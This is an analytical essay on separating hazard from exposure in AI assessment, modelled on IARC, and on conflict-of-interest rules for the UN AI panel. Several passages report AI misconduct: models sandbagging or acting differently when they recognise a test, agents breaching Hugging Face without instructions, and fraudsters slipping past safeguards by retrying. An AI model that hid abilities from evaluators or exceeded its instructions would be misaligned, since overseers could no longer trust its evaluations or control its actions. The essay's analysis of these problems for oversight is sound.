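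People who believed that IARC identifies hazards did perceive lower risks, whichever version they had read. Understanding the distinction between hazard and risk may have calmed them, or people who already thought phones were safe may have been readier to accept that IARC had only identified a hazard. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the researchers did not assign people their prior beliefs.

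*Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a review for the European Food Safety Authority, notes that most participants took the text for a risk assessment however the researchers framed it. Possible reasons given in the review include that the word "risk" often appeared even in the hazard version, and that people may use a mental shortcut in which any hazard is a risk. The first reason supports IARC's decision in 2019 to remove "risks" from the title of its series, but the second suggests that a new title will not achieve much by itself. The review also cites a study in which fewer than a third of food industry professionals could correctly define hazard and risk before they attended a class on controlling hazards.

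The public may also care less about an agent's hazard class than about what the agent is. In April 2024, nine months after the aspartame announcement, a survey asked 1,520 Swedes which factors increase the risk of cancer. *Mind the uncertainties* (Brynskog, Hultstrand and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45.3% named artificial sweeteners and another 24.2% did not know. Only 17.4% named mobile phones, although phone radiation and aspartame are both in Group 2B. The survey asked about sweeteners in general and had no earlier wave for comparison, so it cannot show whether the joint release raised or lowered the share who named them. But the large gap between sweeteners and phones suggests that people rely heavily on impressions other than the classification, perhaps including a general distrust of food additives, which 63% of the sample thought carcinogenic.

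Technical explanations of risk may also spread poorly on social media. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in food safety on social media*, analysed 1,863 posts about aspartame on Weibo, a Chinese platform, from May 2023 to April 2024. Professionals and medical institutions wrote only 23% of them. The most common approach, used in 37.6% of posts, was to describe the risk in technical terms such as quantities and acceptable limits. These posts drew fewer likes and retweets, but did better when the writer added a personal story or told readers what to do. Likes and retweets do not measure understanding, but a correct message that few people share will reach fewer of those who saw the alarming one. "A 70 kg adult can drink nine cans a day" may therefore work better than "40 mg per kilogram", which requires the reader to do the arithmetic.

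### The case against hazard-only classification

In *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded*, Boobis and colleagues (2016) argued that schemes like IARC's rest on a 1970s idea that chemicals are either carcinogens or non-carcinogens. Such schemes put agents of very different potency, such as processed meat and mustard gas, in the same category. Boobis and colleagues blamed these schemes for health scares, unnecessary costs and the loss of useful products, and wanted assessors to consider hazard, dose and exposure together.

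In a related argument, the American Chemistry Council (2018) said in its submission on IARC's rules that whether an agent is a hazard at all can depend on the dose and on how it enters the body. Its example was ethanol, the alcohol in drinks. Ethanol causes cancer in people who drink substantial amounts for years, but the Council maintained that it poses no cancer hazard on the skin or in the small quantities found in some foods. It also argued that some agents cause cancer only above a threshold dose, so they can be incapable of causing it under ordinary conditions. If so, a group that ignores the threshold would warn people about a cancer hazard they do not face.

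IARC could accept the point about route of exposure without assessing risk. Its Working Groups already specify the circumstances in which some agents are hazards, as when they classify the consumption of processed meat or work as a firefighter. Adding "when swallowed" or "when inhaled" wherever the evidence supports it would make classifications more precise with little extra work.

It is difficult to show that a low dose is harmless. By a common rule of thumb for sample sizes, if low doses of an agent raised lifetime cancer risk from 5% to 5.05%, a study would need about three million people in each of two groups, followed for life, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A smaller study would probably find nothing, whether or not the effect existed. Researchers can sometimes establish a threshold by working out how an agent causes cancer, but where they have not, "no hazard at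 low doses" is an assumption. IARC bars its Working Groups from extending a dose–response relationship below the doses that studies have covered.

Boobis and colleagues are right that a group hides differences in potency. But "hazard-only" describes the groups better than the monographs, because IARC's rules allow a Working Group to estimate how risk rises with exposure within the range of the data. The 18% for processed meat is one such estimate. Regulators who read the monograph can often find some information on potency, but most of the public sees only the group.

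### The case for it

IARC's Preamble gives two reasons for naming hazards even when the risk looks low. The first is that even low exposure, if widespread, can affect many people through a small increase in risk, as with processed meat. The second is that nobody has measured exposure in many populations. A risk assessment based on European diets or factories might be wrong for a country where people eat differently or workers have no protective equipment, but a finding that an agent can cause cancer applies in both places.

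Pearce and colleagues (2015) defended IARC more broadly in *IARC Monographs*, a commentary by scientists from the disciplines that identify carcinogens. They found the criticisms of IARC's classifications and Working Groups "unconvincing" and concluded that its procedures give a balanced evaluation and an appropriate indication of the weight of the evidence. They also argued that disagreement by individual scientists with some evaluations does not show that the process has failed. This is a good answer to people who accuse IARC of bias or of overlooking weak studies, but a weaker one to Boobis and colleagues, who could agree that IARC weighs the evidence fairly and still think that the weight of evidence is the wrong thing to classify.

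Keeping the judgements apart can also help protect the hazard finding from disputes about risk. A risk assessment requires more assumptions than a hazard finding does, including how large a safety factor to apply and which people to protect, and a company or government can dispute each one. If one committee made both judgements, members who thought the risk trivial might also rate the evidence of hazard as weaker. In 2023, IARC placed aspartame in Group 2B before JECFA had met, so JECFA's reassuring conclusion could not have influenced the classification.

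### What a regulator loses either way

A regulator cannot set priorities without knowing how potent each agent is. If a labour ministry has inspectors for only one of two Group 1 agents, the classification does not show which one causes more cancer. Consumers also need to know the size of a risk when they choose a substitute. Someone who gives up diet drinks because aspartame is a possible carcinogen may switch to sugary ones, which is an improvement only if they pose the smaller risk. A law that attaches a warning label or a ban directly to a group would be bad policy because it would treat weak and potent carcinogens alike.

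If hazard findings had to wait for exposure data, the people harmed by the delay would mostly be those whose exposure nobody has measured. Suppose a Working Group establishes that a solvent causes bladder cancer, and reliable workplace surveys take another five years. Employers with a safe alternative could have switched in the first year had the finding been published. Manufacturers would also have a reason not to measure exposure, since missing data would delay an unwelcome finding. Governments may see little point in paying for surveys of an agent that no authority has identified as a hazard.

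Aspartame was an unusually easy case because a standing committee had already set a daily limit and there were decades of information about its use, so the hazard finding waited only a month. Most agents that IARC evaluates are not food additives and fall outside JECFA's work, and AI has no comparable committee. A fixed deadline would preserve most of the benefit of joint release without giving anyone a veto. The hazard body would publish on a set date, with a risk assessment if one was ready. If not, it could still report the size of the effect against a stated baseline, which IARC failed to do for processed meat, and list the populations whose exposure remained unknown.

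## How could hazard and exposure be separated for AI?

When IARC classified aspartame, another committee, JECFA, could judge how much of it people can safely consume. AI has no such committee, so an assessment body that wants to separate hazard from exposure must first decide which facts about an AI system count as each. One workable division is to treat what a system can do and tends to do as hazard. Exposure covers who can use the system, with which tools and safeguards, and on what scale.

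*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that people who write about AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, so a fraud would itself be a hazard. On IARC's pattern, the hazard would instead be the system's ability to help with fraud, and the fraud would be the harm.

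### What belongs on each side

| Question about the system | Side | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Can it write a convincing scam message? | Hazard | Tests, studies of people using it |
| Does it deceive people when nobody has asked it to? | Hazard | Tests, incident records |
| Who has access to it? | Exposure | Release terms |
| Which tools can it use, such as email or payments? | Exposure | Product settings |
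| Which safeguards apply, and how often do they fail? | Exposure | Attempts to get past them |
| How many people use it or rely on it? | Exposure | Usage data, surveys |

Tools are hard to classify as hazard or exposure because they change what a system can do. A language model without email access, for example, cannot send scam emails. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) counts "affordances", the actions that a system's surroundings permit, as a source of hazard. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a deployment may gain tools after its evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete. A hazard finding would last longer if assessors tested the system with the strongest tools it could plausibly get and named those tools in the finding. The tools that users actually have would then count as exposure.

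Refusals are also hard to classify, because a model's trained habit of turning down harmful requests could count as a tendency of the model or as a safeguard. The simplest test would be whether a user can remove the training.

If other people can remove a model's refusals, those refusals are a safeguard and belong under exposure. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) rates developers' ability to prevent misuse of open-weight models as "almost none", because other people can retrain them for malicious purposes. Assessors should therefore grade hazard with refusals weakened or switched off. A tendency that appears without any harmful request, such as deceiving the user, would remain part of the hazard.

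This division seems to conflict with the Panel's statement that "the unit of evaluation must be the deployed system", which includes the model's tools, environment and users. The statement is right about risk but too broad about hazard, as the Panel's own discussion of health shows. General-purpose AI saves time on medical paperwork, but people also consult the same systems about possible diagnoses, where a fluent falsehood can do serious harm. The Panel writes that "the technology is identical, but the stakes are not." A single hazard finding, that these systems state falsehoods fluently, covers both uses. A body that evaluated only deployed systems would have to establish that finding again for every product and could not warn anyone before a release.

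Companies' decisions also affect exposure to AI much more than they affect exposure to bacon. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the Panel's report but calls one of its points sensible: that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. An exposure assessment could meet part of this criticism by naming who decided to release a system, connect it to a tool or remove a safeguard.

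### A worked example: fraud

Imagine an AI system that can write convincing scam messages. A rough estimate of the frauds people commit with it in a year is:

users × share who attempt fraud × share not stopped × share that succeed

If an AI system has 10 million users and 1 in 10,000 attempts fraud, 1,000 people try. If safeguards stop 95% of them, 50 remain, and if 10% of those succeed, there are five frauds. The table compares this with two other ways of releasing the same system. All the figures are invented.

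| Release | Users | Attempt fraud | Not stopped | Succeed | Frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service with safeguards | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| Open weights, no safeguards | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 10% | 100 |
| Internal use with safeguards | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 10% | 0.0005 |

The hazard grade is the same in all three cases because the system has the same abilities. Expected harm is 200,000 times higher with open weights than with internal use.

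The open-weight figure is probably too low, because fraudsters have a reason to choose a system that will not refuse them. If 1 in 1,000 users attempted fraud, there would be 1,000 cases. Nobody could check this directly, since developers cannot monitor how people use downloaded models.

Safeguards that a developer reports as stopping 95% of harmful requests may stop fewer than 95% of fraudsters, because a fraudster can try more than once. If each fraudster tries ten times, and each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, about 40% of fraudsters will get through at least once. The public service would then produce about 40 frauds instead of five. To measure how much harm the system adds, a regulator would also need to subtract the frauds that would have succeeded without AI.

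The share that succeed depends partly on the victims and their banks. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) adapts a model from climate research that treats vulnerability and the response to a hazard as separate components of risk. The two-part scheme can count both as conditions of exposure, provided assessors do not assume those conditions are the same everywhere. The United Nations report notes that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data, and that a scam in East Africa might use mobile money and a local language. Safeguards that stop 95% of fraudsters in English may stop far fewer in that language.

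### Biological misuse: a hazard without a risk estimate

For biological misuse, the Panel has evidence about the hazard but cannot estimate the risk. It reports studies showing that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents. It adds that the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic remain poorly understood.

An estimate like the one for fraud would require knowing how many people would try, what share of them safeguards or other obstacles would stop, and what share of the rest would succeed. Nobody has good figures for these, and multiplying guesses would give a number that looked more reliable than it was. The Panel was therefore right to report the hazard evidence without such an estimate.

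However, it could have said more about the strength of that evidence. "Studies show" might describe several careful experiments that agree or a few weak ones, and IARC's terms "sufficient" and "limited" would distinguish the two. A graded finding could also list the missing exposure data, so that governments would know what research to pay for. Even then, the estimate would be incomplete, because the Panel's mandate excludes military uses.

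### How companies and the EU draw the line

Several AI companies already use something close to a hazard grade. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. These frameworks typically set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company says it will need stronger safeguards.

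OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main thresholds. The company does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The stricter rule makes sense when the possible harm is very large. A 0.0005 probability of a single fraud is negligible, but the same probability of an event that kills a million people amounts to 500 expected deaths.

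OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how one hazard can come with two exposures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This meant that "with the right tools and access" it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Two days later, OpenAI began a broad release. It kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). From the word "Critical" alone, the public would have learned little about the risk from the version most people could use. OpenAI acknowledged that the restriction would also block some legitimate defensive work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

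OpenAI also examines safeguards separately from capabilities. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes Safeguards Reports, which an internal group considers alongside capability findings before judging the remaining risk. This resembles the division between IARC and JECFA, except that OpenAI makes both judgements and also sells the product.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mixes the two sides more openly, listing "capability or usage" thresholds. Its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns ability, specifically whether a system could significantly help people with basic technical training. Its threshold for misaligned systems, meaning those that might pursue goals their developers did not intend, also requires that people rely heavily on the system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. A model could therefore cross this threshold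 without changing, because a company gave it more access. Combining the two is sensible for a company deciding on precautions, but an assessment body would need to report ability and access separately to compare two models.

A single risk score doesn't show how much of the risk comes from severity and how much from likelihood. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to give each hazard a score from 1 to 64. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, a very severe but unlikely hazard gets the same score as a mild but very likely one that is equally easy to observe. A regulator would probably want to treat the two differently.

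The EU AI Act uses computing power as a stand-in for hazard. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act also lets the European Commission consider exposure, including the number of users, when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk. Separately, the Act classes many AI systems as high-risk because of how they are used, for example in hiring. Regulators can check a compute threshold before a model is released, but compute is a crude measure of ability. The United Nations report cites research in which small open models, after further training, were as persuasive as the most advanced ones. OpenAI relies on compute thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, but not in its own Preparedness Framework.

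### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

A chemist can specify a substance exactly, but an AI model's measured abilities depend on how people set it up. According to research the Panel cites, additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different prompts increased persuasiveness by up to another 27%. Testers can also miss abilities by not trying hard enough, so a low score may not mean that a model is weak. Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still includes a 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

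Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The Panel warns that a model could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, with or without human instructions to do so. This makes negative results less trustworthy than positive ones, because a model can hide an ability but cannot repeatedly complete new and difficult tasks that require an ability it lacks. (Success on old tasks is weaker evidence, because the model may have memorised published answers.) Hazard findings should therefore be easier to defend than findings of safety, as they are at IARC.

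Companies already struggle to rule abilities out. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. OpenAI treated Astra with caution before it had firm evidence, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) only that it could not rule out a critical level of ability. An assessment body would need a category for abilities that have been neither shown nor ruled out, since these call for different precautions from abilities shown to be absent.

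The fraud formula assumes that a person wants to commit fraud, but an autonomous AI agent can cause harm that no user intended. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's agents breached Hugging Face without instructions to target it. For such harm, the number of times an agent runs and the systems it can reach matter more than the number of users. If 1,000 employees each start 100 agent runs on 250 working days, they produce 25 million runs a year. If an agent seriously exceeds its instructions in one run per million, and monitoring misses 5% of those cases, 1.25 cases a year will go unstopped. The same number of employees produced 0.0005 frauds in the earlier example. These figures are also invented, but they show why exposure can be high before a public release.

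Rare catastrophes are the hardest risks to estimate. IARC could estimate the effect of processed meat because researchers had compared people who ate different amounts. Nobody can draw a similar dose–response curve for AI catastrophes, because none have happened. By a standard statistical rule, if n years pass without an event, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n a year, at 95% confidence. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with a rate of up to about one a year, and it would take about 3,000 such years under unchanged conditions to show that the annual rate is below one in 1,000. Reducing exposure also might not reduce the danger proportionally, since a single determined group might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

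Analysts can break a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one, but they may overlook a route to disaster. Developers can also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases a goal to work towards and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

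Expert surveys are another limited substitute. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts how vulnerable different groups were to various AI risks. The experts reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median answer was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of cases where it was "moderately vulnerable". Surveys may therefore help a panel identify the most vulnerable groups, but they are a poor basis for ranking those in the middle. A panel that uses such judgements should label them as opinion so that readers do not mistake them for measured rates.

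### Should a body classify models or capabilities?

A monograph on a named AI model would probably describe a product that few people still used by the time it was published. IARC takes around 21 months to go from announcing an evaluation to publishing the full monograph, while OpenAI took 27 days to go from its warning about Astra to a broad release. The United Nations report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, it would grow between eightfold and almost fortyfold in 21 months.

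Adopting the companies' thresholds would not solve this, because the companies keep changing them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, one of which revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework. If a body relied on either company's definitions, a model's classification could change simply because its developer had revised them.

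If an AI body classified kinds of capability rather than individual models, its findings would remain useful after the tested models were no longer in use. IARC took this approach when it classified processed meat as a category rather than assessing particular brands. An AI body could similarly assess the evidence that current AI can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. Anthropic already expects to analyse similar models together in its risk reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months rather than with each release.

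The categories would have to be narrow. "AI can help with fraud" is true of almost any language model and gives a regulator no reason to treat one differently from another. A useful category would specify the task, the tools, the user's skill and how much the AI helps compared with other sources. Someone would still have to decide whether a particular model belonged in it, and a developer could argue that its model fell just short. The body could reduce such disputes by publishing a test with each category and letting independent evaluators apply it to new models. It would also need to revise the tests as models improved or learned to recognise them, and to watch for dangerous abilities that fit no existing category.

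Exposure assessments would need faster updates than hazard findings. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that working groups publish reports twice a year and special reports on urgent topics, initially as preliminary drafts. Even six months may be too long if a developer releases a model's weights the day after a report appears. Events such as a release of weights, the removal of an important safeguard or a large expansion of an agent's access should therefore trigger an update. The body could then revise the exposure assessment within days and leave the hazard finding unchanged unless there was new evidence about what the system can do.

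## Who should be allowed to write and decide?

Many of the people who know the most about an industrial chemical or an AI system work for the company that makes it. IARC lets company employees attend its meetings and sometimes advise, but only experts in whom it has found no disqualifying conflict of interest can decide the classification. The UN Panel does not separate advisers from decision-makers in this way. In June 2026, four of its 40 members had their main job at a large US technology firm, and nothing in its founding resolution gives them a smaller role than other members.

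### What each participant may do

IARC sorts everyone at a monograph meeting into five categories. Working Group members write the volume and decide the classifications. Invited Specialists have knowledge the group needs but can't be members because of a conflict of interest. Health agencies may send representatives. Companies and other interested parties may ask to send scientists as Observers. IARC staff serve as the secretariat.

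| Participant | Drafts text | Joins discussions | Takes part in evaluations | Can chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group member | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invited Specialist | Only on exposure | Yes | No | No |
| Health agency representative | No | When the chair allows | No | No |
| Observer | No | When the chair allows | No | No |
| IARC secretariat | When needed or when a chair asks | Yes | Only to explain the Preamble | No |

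IARC picks the chairs from among the members, but the members may propose someone else to chair the meeting when it opens. It admits few Observers and tries to balance the interests they represent. Neither Observers nor outsiders may lobby participants at any time, and participants must report anyone who tries.

Invited Specialists may draft text on exposure because they often know more about it than anyone else. A chemist at a solvent manufacturer, for example, may have years of measurements of what workers inhale. Exposure does not affect IARC's classification, so the exception carries little danger outside the part of the exposure section that reviews how well the main human studies measured exposure. A specialist who persuaded the group that those studies measured it badly could weaken the human evidence. IARC bars specialists from drafting anything that interprets cancer data, which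 should keep them away from that review if the chairs enforce the rule strictly.

The secretariat has more influence than the table shows. Its staff cannot vote on a solvent, but they recruit the people who decide, judge whether those people have conflicts of interest, and run the first search for studies.

IARC's *List of Participants* (2019), from a November meeting on industrial chemicals, names 13 Working Group members, one representative of a French agency and ten IARC staff. No Invited Specialists or Observers attended. This suggests that IARC can evaluate at least some chemicals without anyone from the industry present.

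### How IARC checks for conflicts

Candidates fill in a WHO declaration of interests before IARC invites them. The form covers jobs, consulting, investments and other financial interests, research funding for them or their institution, and pay for appearing as an expert witness, which later became a grievance in the dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate. Candidates must also list non-financial interests, such as public positions they have taken on the subject. IARC's staff then decide whether any of these interests should limit a candidate's role.

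About two months before the meeting, IARC posts the participants' names and affiliations with a summary of their declared interests, so that outsiders can report anything missing. Participants update their declarations when the meeting opens, and the staff review them again. IARC discloses the relevant interests to everyone at the meeting and prints them in the published volume. It also expects members not to do paid work related to the agents under review until the volume is out.

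IARC does not always seem to keep to this timetable. Its list for the November 2019 meeting is dated 31 October, five days before the meeting. Unless IARC had posted an earlier version, outsiders had less than a week to report an undeclared conflict. The list also covers only conflicts that IARC considers "pertinent and significant", and it shows none for the 13 members. Readers cannot tell whether a member declared nothing or declared something that the staff thought minor.

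A different problem is that members may have to assess their own research, because IARC looks for people who have published on the agent. IARC requires people unconnected with a study to write or check its summary and to lead the discussion of it, in the subgroup and again in plenary. The study's author may still speak and helps grade the evidence as a whole. For example, if only three good studies of a solvent's effect on people exist and a member wrote one of them, that member helps decide whether the three provide "sufficient" evidence.

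IARC lets scientists evaluate agents they have studied because it values specialised knowledge. It says decades of experience show that the overwhelming majority of members are committed to objective evaluation rather than to promoting their own results. For this it cites an article that Christopher Wild, then its Director, co-wrote with a former head of the monographs programme, so the agency is judging itself. Still, a rule that excluded everyone who had studied an agent would leave the decision to people who knew much less about it.

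### How the rules became stricter

In 2002, two scientists who had helped to build the monographs programme accused it of giving in to industry. James Huff had run the programme in the late 1970s, and Lorenzo Tomatis had founded it and later directed the agency. In separate articles, both argued that scientists with industry ties had gained too much influence over the evaluations. Huff also objected that Working Groups were using arguments about mechanisms to lower the classification of chemicals that caused tumours in animals.

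IARC became more open over the next few years. It began to accept nominations of agents from the public in 2003, and nominations of experts in 2006. The Preamble's present rules on disclosing interests and lobbying cite articles that IARC's staff published in 2004 and 2005. IARC does not credit Huff and Tomatis with any of this, but the timing suggests that their criticism helped.

By 2019, the loudest complaints came from the other side, as industry groups argued that IARC had shut their scientists out. Being attacked from both sides doesn't show that IARC had found the right balance, because the two attacks were 17 years apart and IARC had changed its practice in between.

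### Is employment the same as bias?

The American Chemistry Council, responding to the revised Preamble, alleged that IARC allows experts from outside universities and research institutes to take part only as observers, apparently because it believes their employers give them a conflict of interest. This allegation is too broad, since the 13 members on the November 2019 list included staff of two regulators, the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Chemicals Agency. But none of the 13 worked for a company, so the complaint is consistent with the list where industry scientists are concerned.

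The Council's better argument is that money is not the only source of bias. It cites "white hat bias", the distortion of evidence for a cause people believe is righteous, and the wish for academic or public recognition. This is a real problem. A professor who has warned about a solvent for 20 years would be embarrassed if the Working Group placed it in Group 3, and might find reasons to prefer 2A.

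IARC's rules address part of the objection. The agency excludes people for conflicts of interest, not for working in the private sector, so a toxicologist whose company has nothing to do with solvents might qualify to review them. It asks about public positions as well as income, and it considers the diversity of scientific views when it selects a group. An industry scientist with a conflict can still contribute as an Invited Specialist. However, IARC does not explain how strongly someone must have argued for a view to be disqualified.

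The conflict-of-interest policy of the IPCC (2024), which dates from 2011, distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias. Someone has a conflict of interest if they could gain directly and materially from the outcome of a report. A strongly held view counts as a bias, which the IPCC manages by appointing authors who disagree with one another. The policy explicitly makes no judgement of anyone's character.

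Balancing views in this way works because members can answer each other's arguments. Balancing employers works less well. All the makers of a solvent would gain from a lenient classification, so adding a second manufacturer would make the imbalance worse. Adding someone from a company that sells a substitute would create an opposite incentive, but both members would still have an incentive to favor a particular result.

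AI companies' interests diverge more than those of solvent makers. If the UN Panel found that open weights were especially dangerous, a company that sells access to closed models might benefit, while one that releases its weights might lose. But both would face higher costs if governments acted on a finding that every advanced model needs stronger safeguards. Employees of rival firms on a panel would therefore balance each other on some questions but lean the same way on others.

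Academics have a stake in AI too. Oweke notes in the Council on Foreign Relations article on the Panel that industry heavily funds AI research, so a professor may depend on a company without working for it. Researchers also gain grants and standing when an official report stresses their subject. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) observe that the Panel's emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophic risk matches the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. They do not doubt these members' integrity, but they want the Panel to explain how it chose and ranked its topics.

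This is a sensible request, although the match proves little. People tend to research what they think is important, so the same members might have chosen the same emphasis with no career at stake. Excluding everyone with a known position would also leave few experts to appoint. Explaining the choice of topics would at least let readers judge the reasons for it.

### What other bodies require

Bodies that collect declarations differ in how much of them they publish. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' individual forms in a searchable database, while WHO discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential, and its secretariat destroys them five years after the end of the assessment cycle the person took part in.

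Confidential conflict-of-interest forms offer protection only if someone independent examines them carefully. At the IPCC, scientific leaders check each author's form before the author starts work. They can refer hard cases to a committee of the IPCC's elected executive and two legal experts from UN agencies. Nobody may rule on their own case. An author can often resolve a conflict by selling shares or staying out of certain discussions. If the conflict cannot be resolved, the committee may let an author with a unique contribution continue, but it must publish the conflict and its reasons for allowing the exception.

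The IPCC considers only current interests, which include a pending job application but not the possibility of applying for a job. An author who left an oil company last month may therefore have no conflict under the policy, though most readers would want to know about the job. Readers would learn more under IARC's system if the person declared the job, because the agency publishes a summary of declared interests before the meeting.

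The European Union set the strictest rule for the scientific panel that supports enforcement of its AI Act. *Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (European Commission, 2025), an article of the regulation that created the panel, bars experts from being employed by an AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their term. They must declare other interests, including relevant ones of close family members, and the EU's AI Office can dismiss anyone who breaks the rules. The regulation's recitals, *Scientific panel of independent experts* (European Commission, 2025), add that the declarations should be public.

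| Body | Can someone employed by an affected company help decide? | Who judges the declarations? | What can the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC | Not if IARC finds a disqualifying conflict | IARC staff | A summary before the meeting |
| IPCC | Only if the person resolves the conflict or receives an exception | Scientific leaders, with a committee for hard cases | Exceptions and the reasons for them |
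| EU AI Act panel | No | The AI Office can act on breaches | Declarations, according to the recitals |
| UN Panel | Yes | The resolution names nobody | Short biographies |

The EU can be strict partly because its panel helps a regulator enforce the law against AI companies, and an employee of one of those companies would have a serious conflict of interest. The panel may have up to 60 experts, who are paid for their tasks. Its members can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company, a power the UN Panel lacks, so the EU panel has less need for insiders.

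### Who sits on the UN Panel?

According to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, four members work at large US firms. They lead Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, AI and healthcare research at Google DeepMind, research on alignment and governance at Meta, and science at Salesforce. Most of the others are academics, some of whom have founded companies.

The EU's rule would exclude these four and probably at least two more, making six of the 40, or 15%. The two are a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-owned bank that develops AI models, and a co-founder and chief scientist of Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that sells AI models. Several other members founded or run smaller firms that work with AI. Whether the rule would exclude them depends on what the firms sell and on the members' current contracts, which the biographies do not describe.

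The UN General Assembly's limit of two members per employer prevents one company from dominating the Panel, but it does not prevent the industry as a whole from doing so. Twenty companies could have filled all 40 seats with two employees each, although such a list would probably have failed the separate requirement that the Panel be interdisciplinary.

Four of the Panel's 40 members could easily be outvoted, but the Panel does not work mainly by voting. The United Nations report describes its findings as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every detail. Under this rule, one persistent objector can delay a paragraph until the others agree to soften it. The Panel has not published a threshold for consensus, so outsiders cannot tell how much resistance it takes to change a finding.

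Members serve in their personal capacity, but a member's employer still controls their salary and career. Oweke notes that some of the technology firms with employees on the Panel have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. A member from such a firm might hesitate over a sentence that could damage it, even if no manager ever mentioned the matter.

Ties to governments raise the same question. When the General Assembly voted on the members in February 2026, Ukraine abstained. Its representative said that the Russian nominee's close links with Russian institutions, including a post managing a state-owned bank, raised "serious concerns regarding a potential conflict of interest", according to the United Nations record of the debate. The Panel's website describes the post more narrowly, as managing director for human-centric AI. The Russian member also chairs Russia's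 national AI ethics commission, and Japan's member chairs a committee on AI strategy under the Cabinet Office. A reader assessing a finding about state use of AI would want to know about such posts, although they are not evidence of bias and experts from governments can be valuable, as they are at IARC.

### What the Panel discloses

Governments made disclosure of conflicts of interest compulsory while negotiating the resolution. A draft circulated in June "encourages" candidates to disclose "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest" (United Nations, 2025). The next draft, dated 24 June, "requires" disclosure but drops the words "actual, potential and perceived" (United Nations, 2025). The final resolution kept both changes, which gave candidates some room to leave out an interest that they did not themselves regard as a conflict.

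The resolution does not require the disclosures to be published, and it does not specify who judges them after appointment. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed rules, so the UN Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write them. They will therefore be writing rules that govern their own interests as well as everyone else's. At the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of all member states adopted the conflict-of-interest policy.

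In its FAQ, the United Nations presents the disclosure requirement and members' service in a personal capacity as the Panel's safeguards for impartiality. A week after the Panel's July 2026 report came out, Tucker and colleagues pointed out that it named the Panel's donors but included no declarations of individual members' interests. They added that this was not evidence of capture. They asked the Panel to publish a full declaration of interests for every member and to set up a standing committee with rules on when members must recuse themselves.

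In September, the Panel's members' page still gave only short biographies. On 25 September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" after Byline Times investigated the Panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. A tie to a company's funder is usually weaker than a job at the company, and its importance depends on who received how much, when and for what. An itemised declaration would have given those facts from the start.

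The timing was also unfortunate, because the Panel had published its brief on OpenAI's agents four days earlier. A reader who disliked the brief now had a reason to dismiss it without examining the evidence. The *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, from the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report no matter how competent its panel is.

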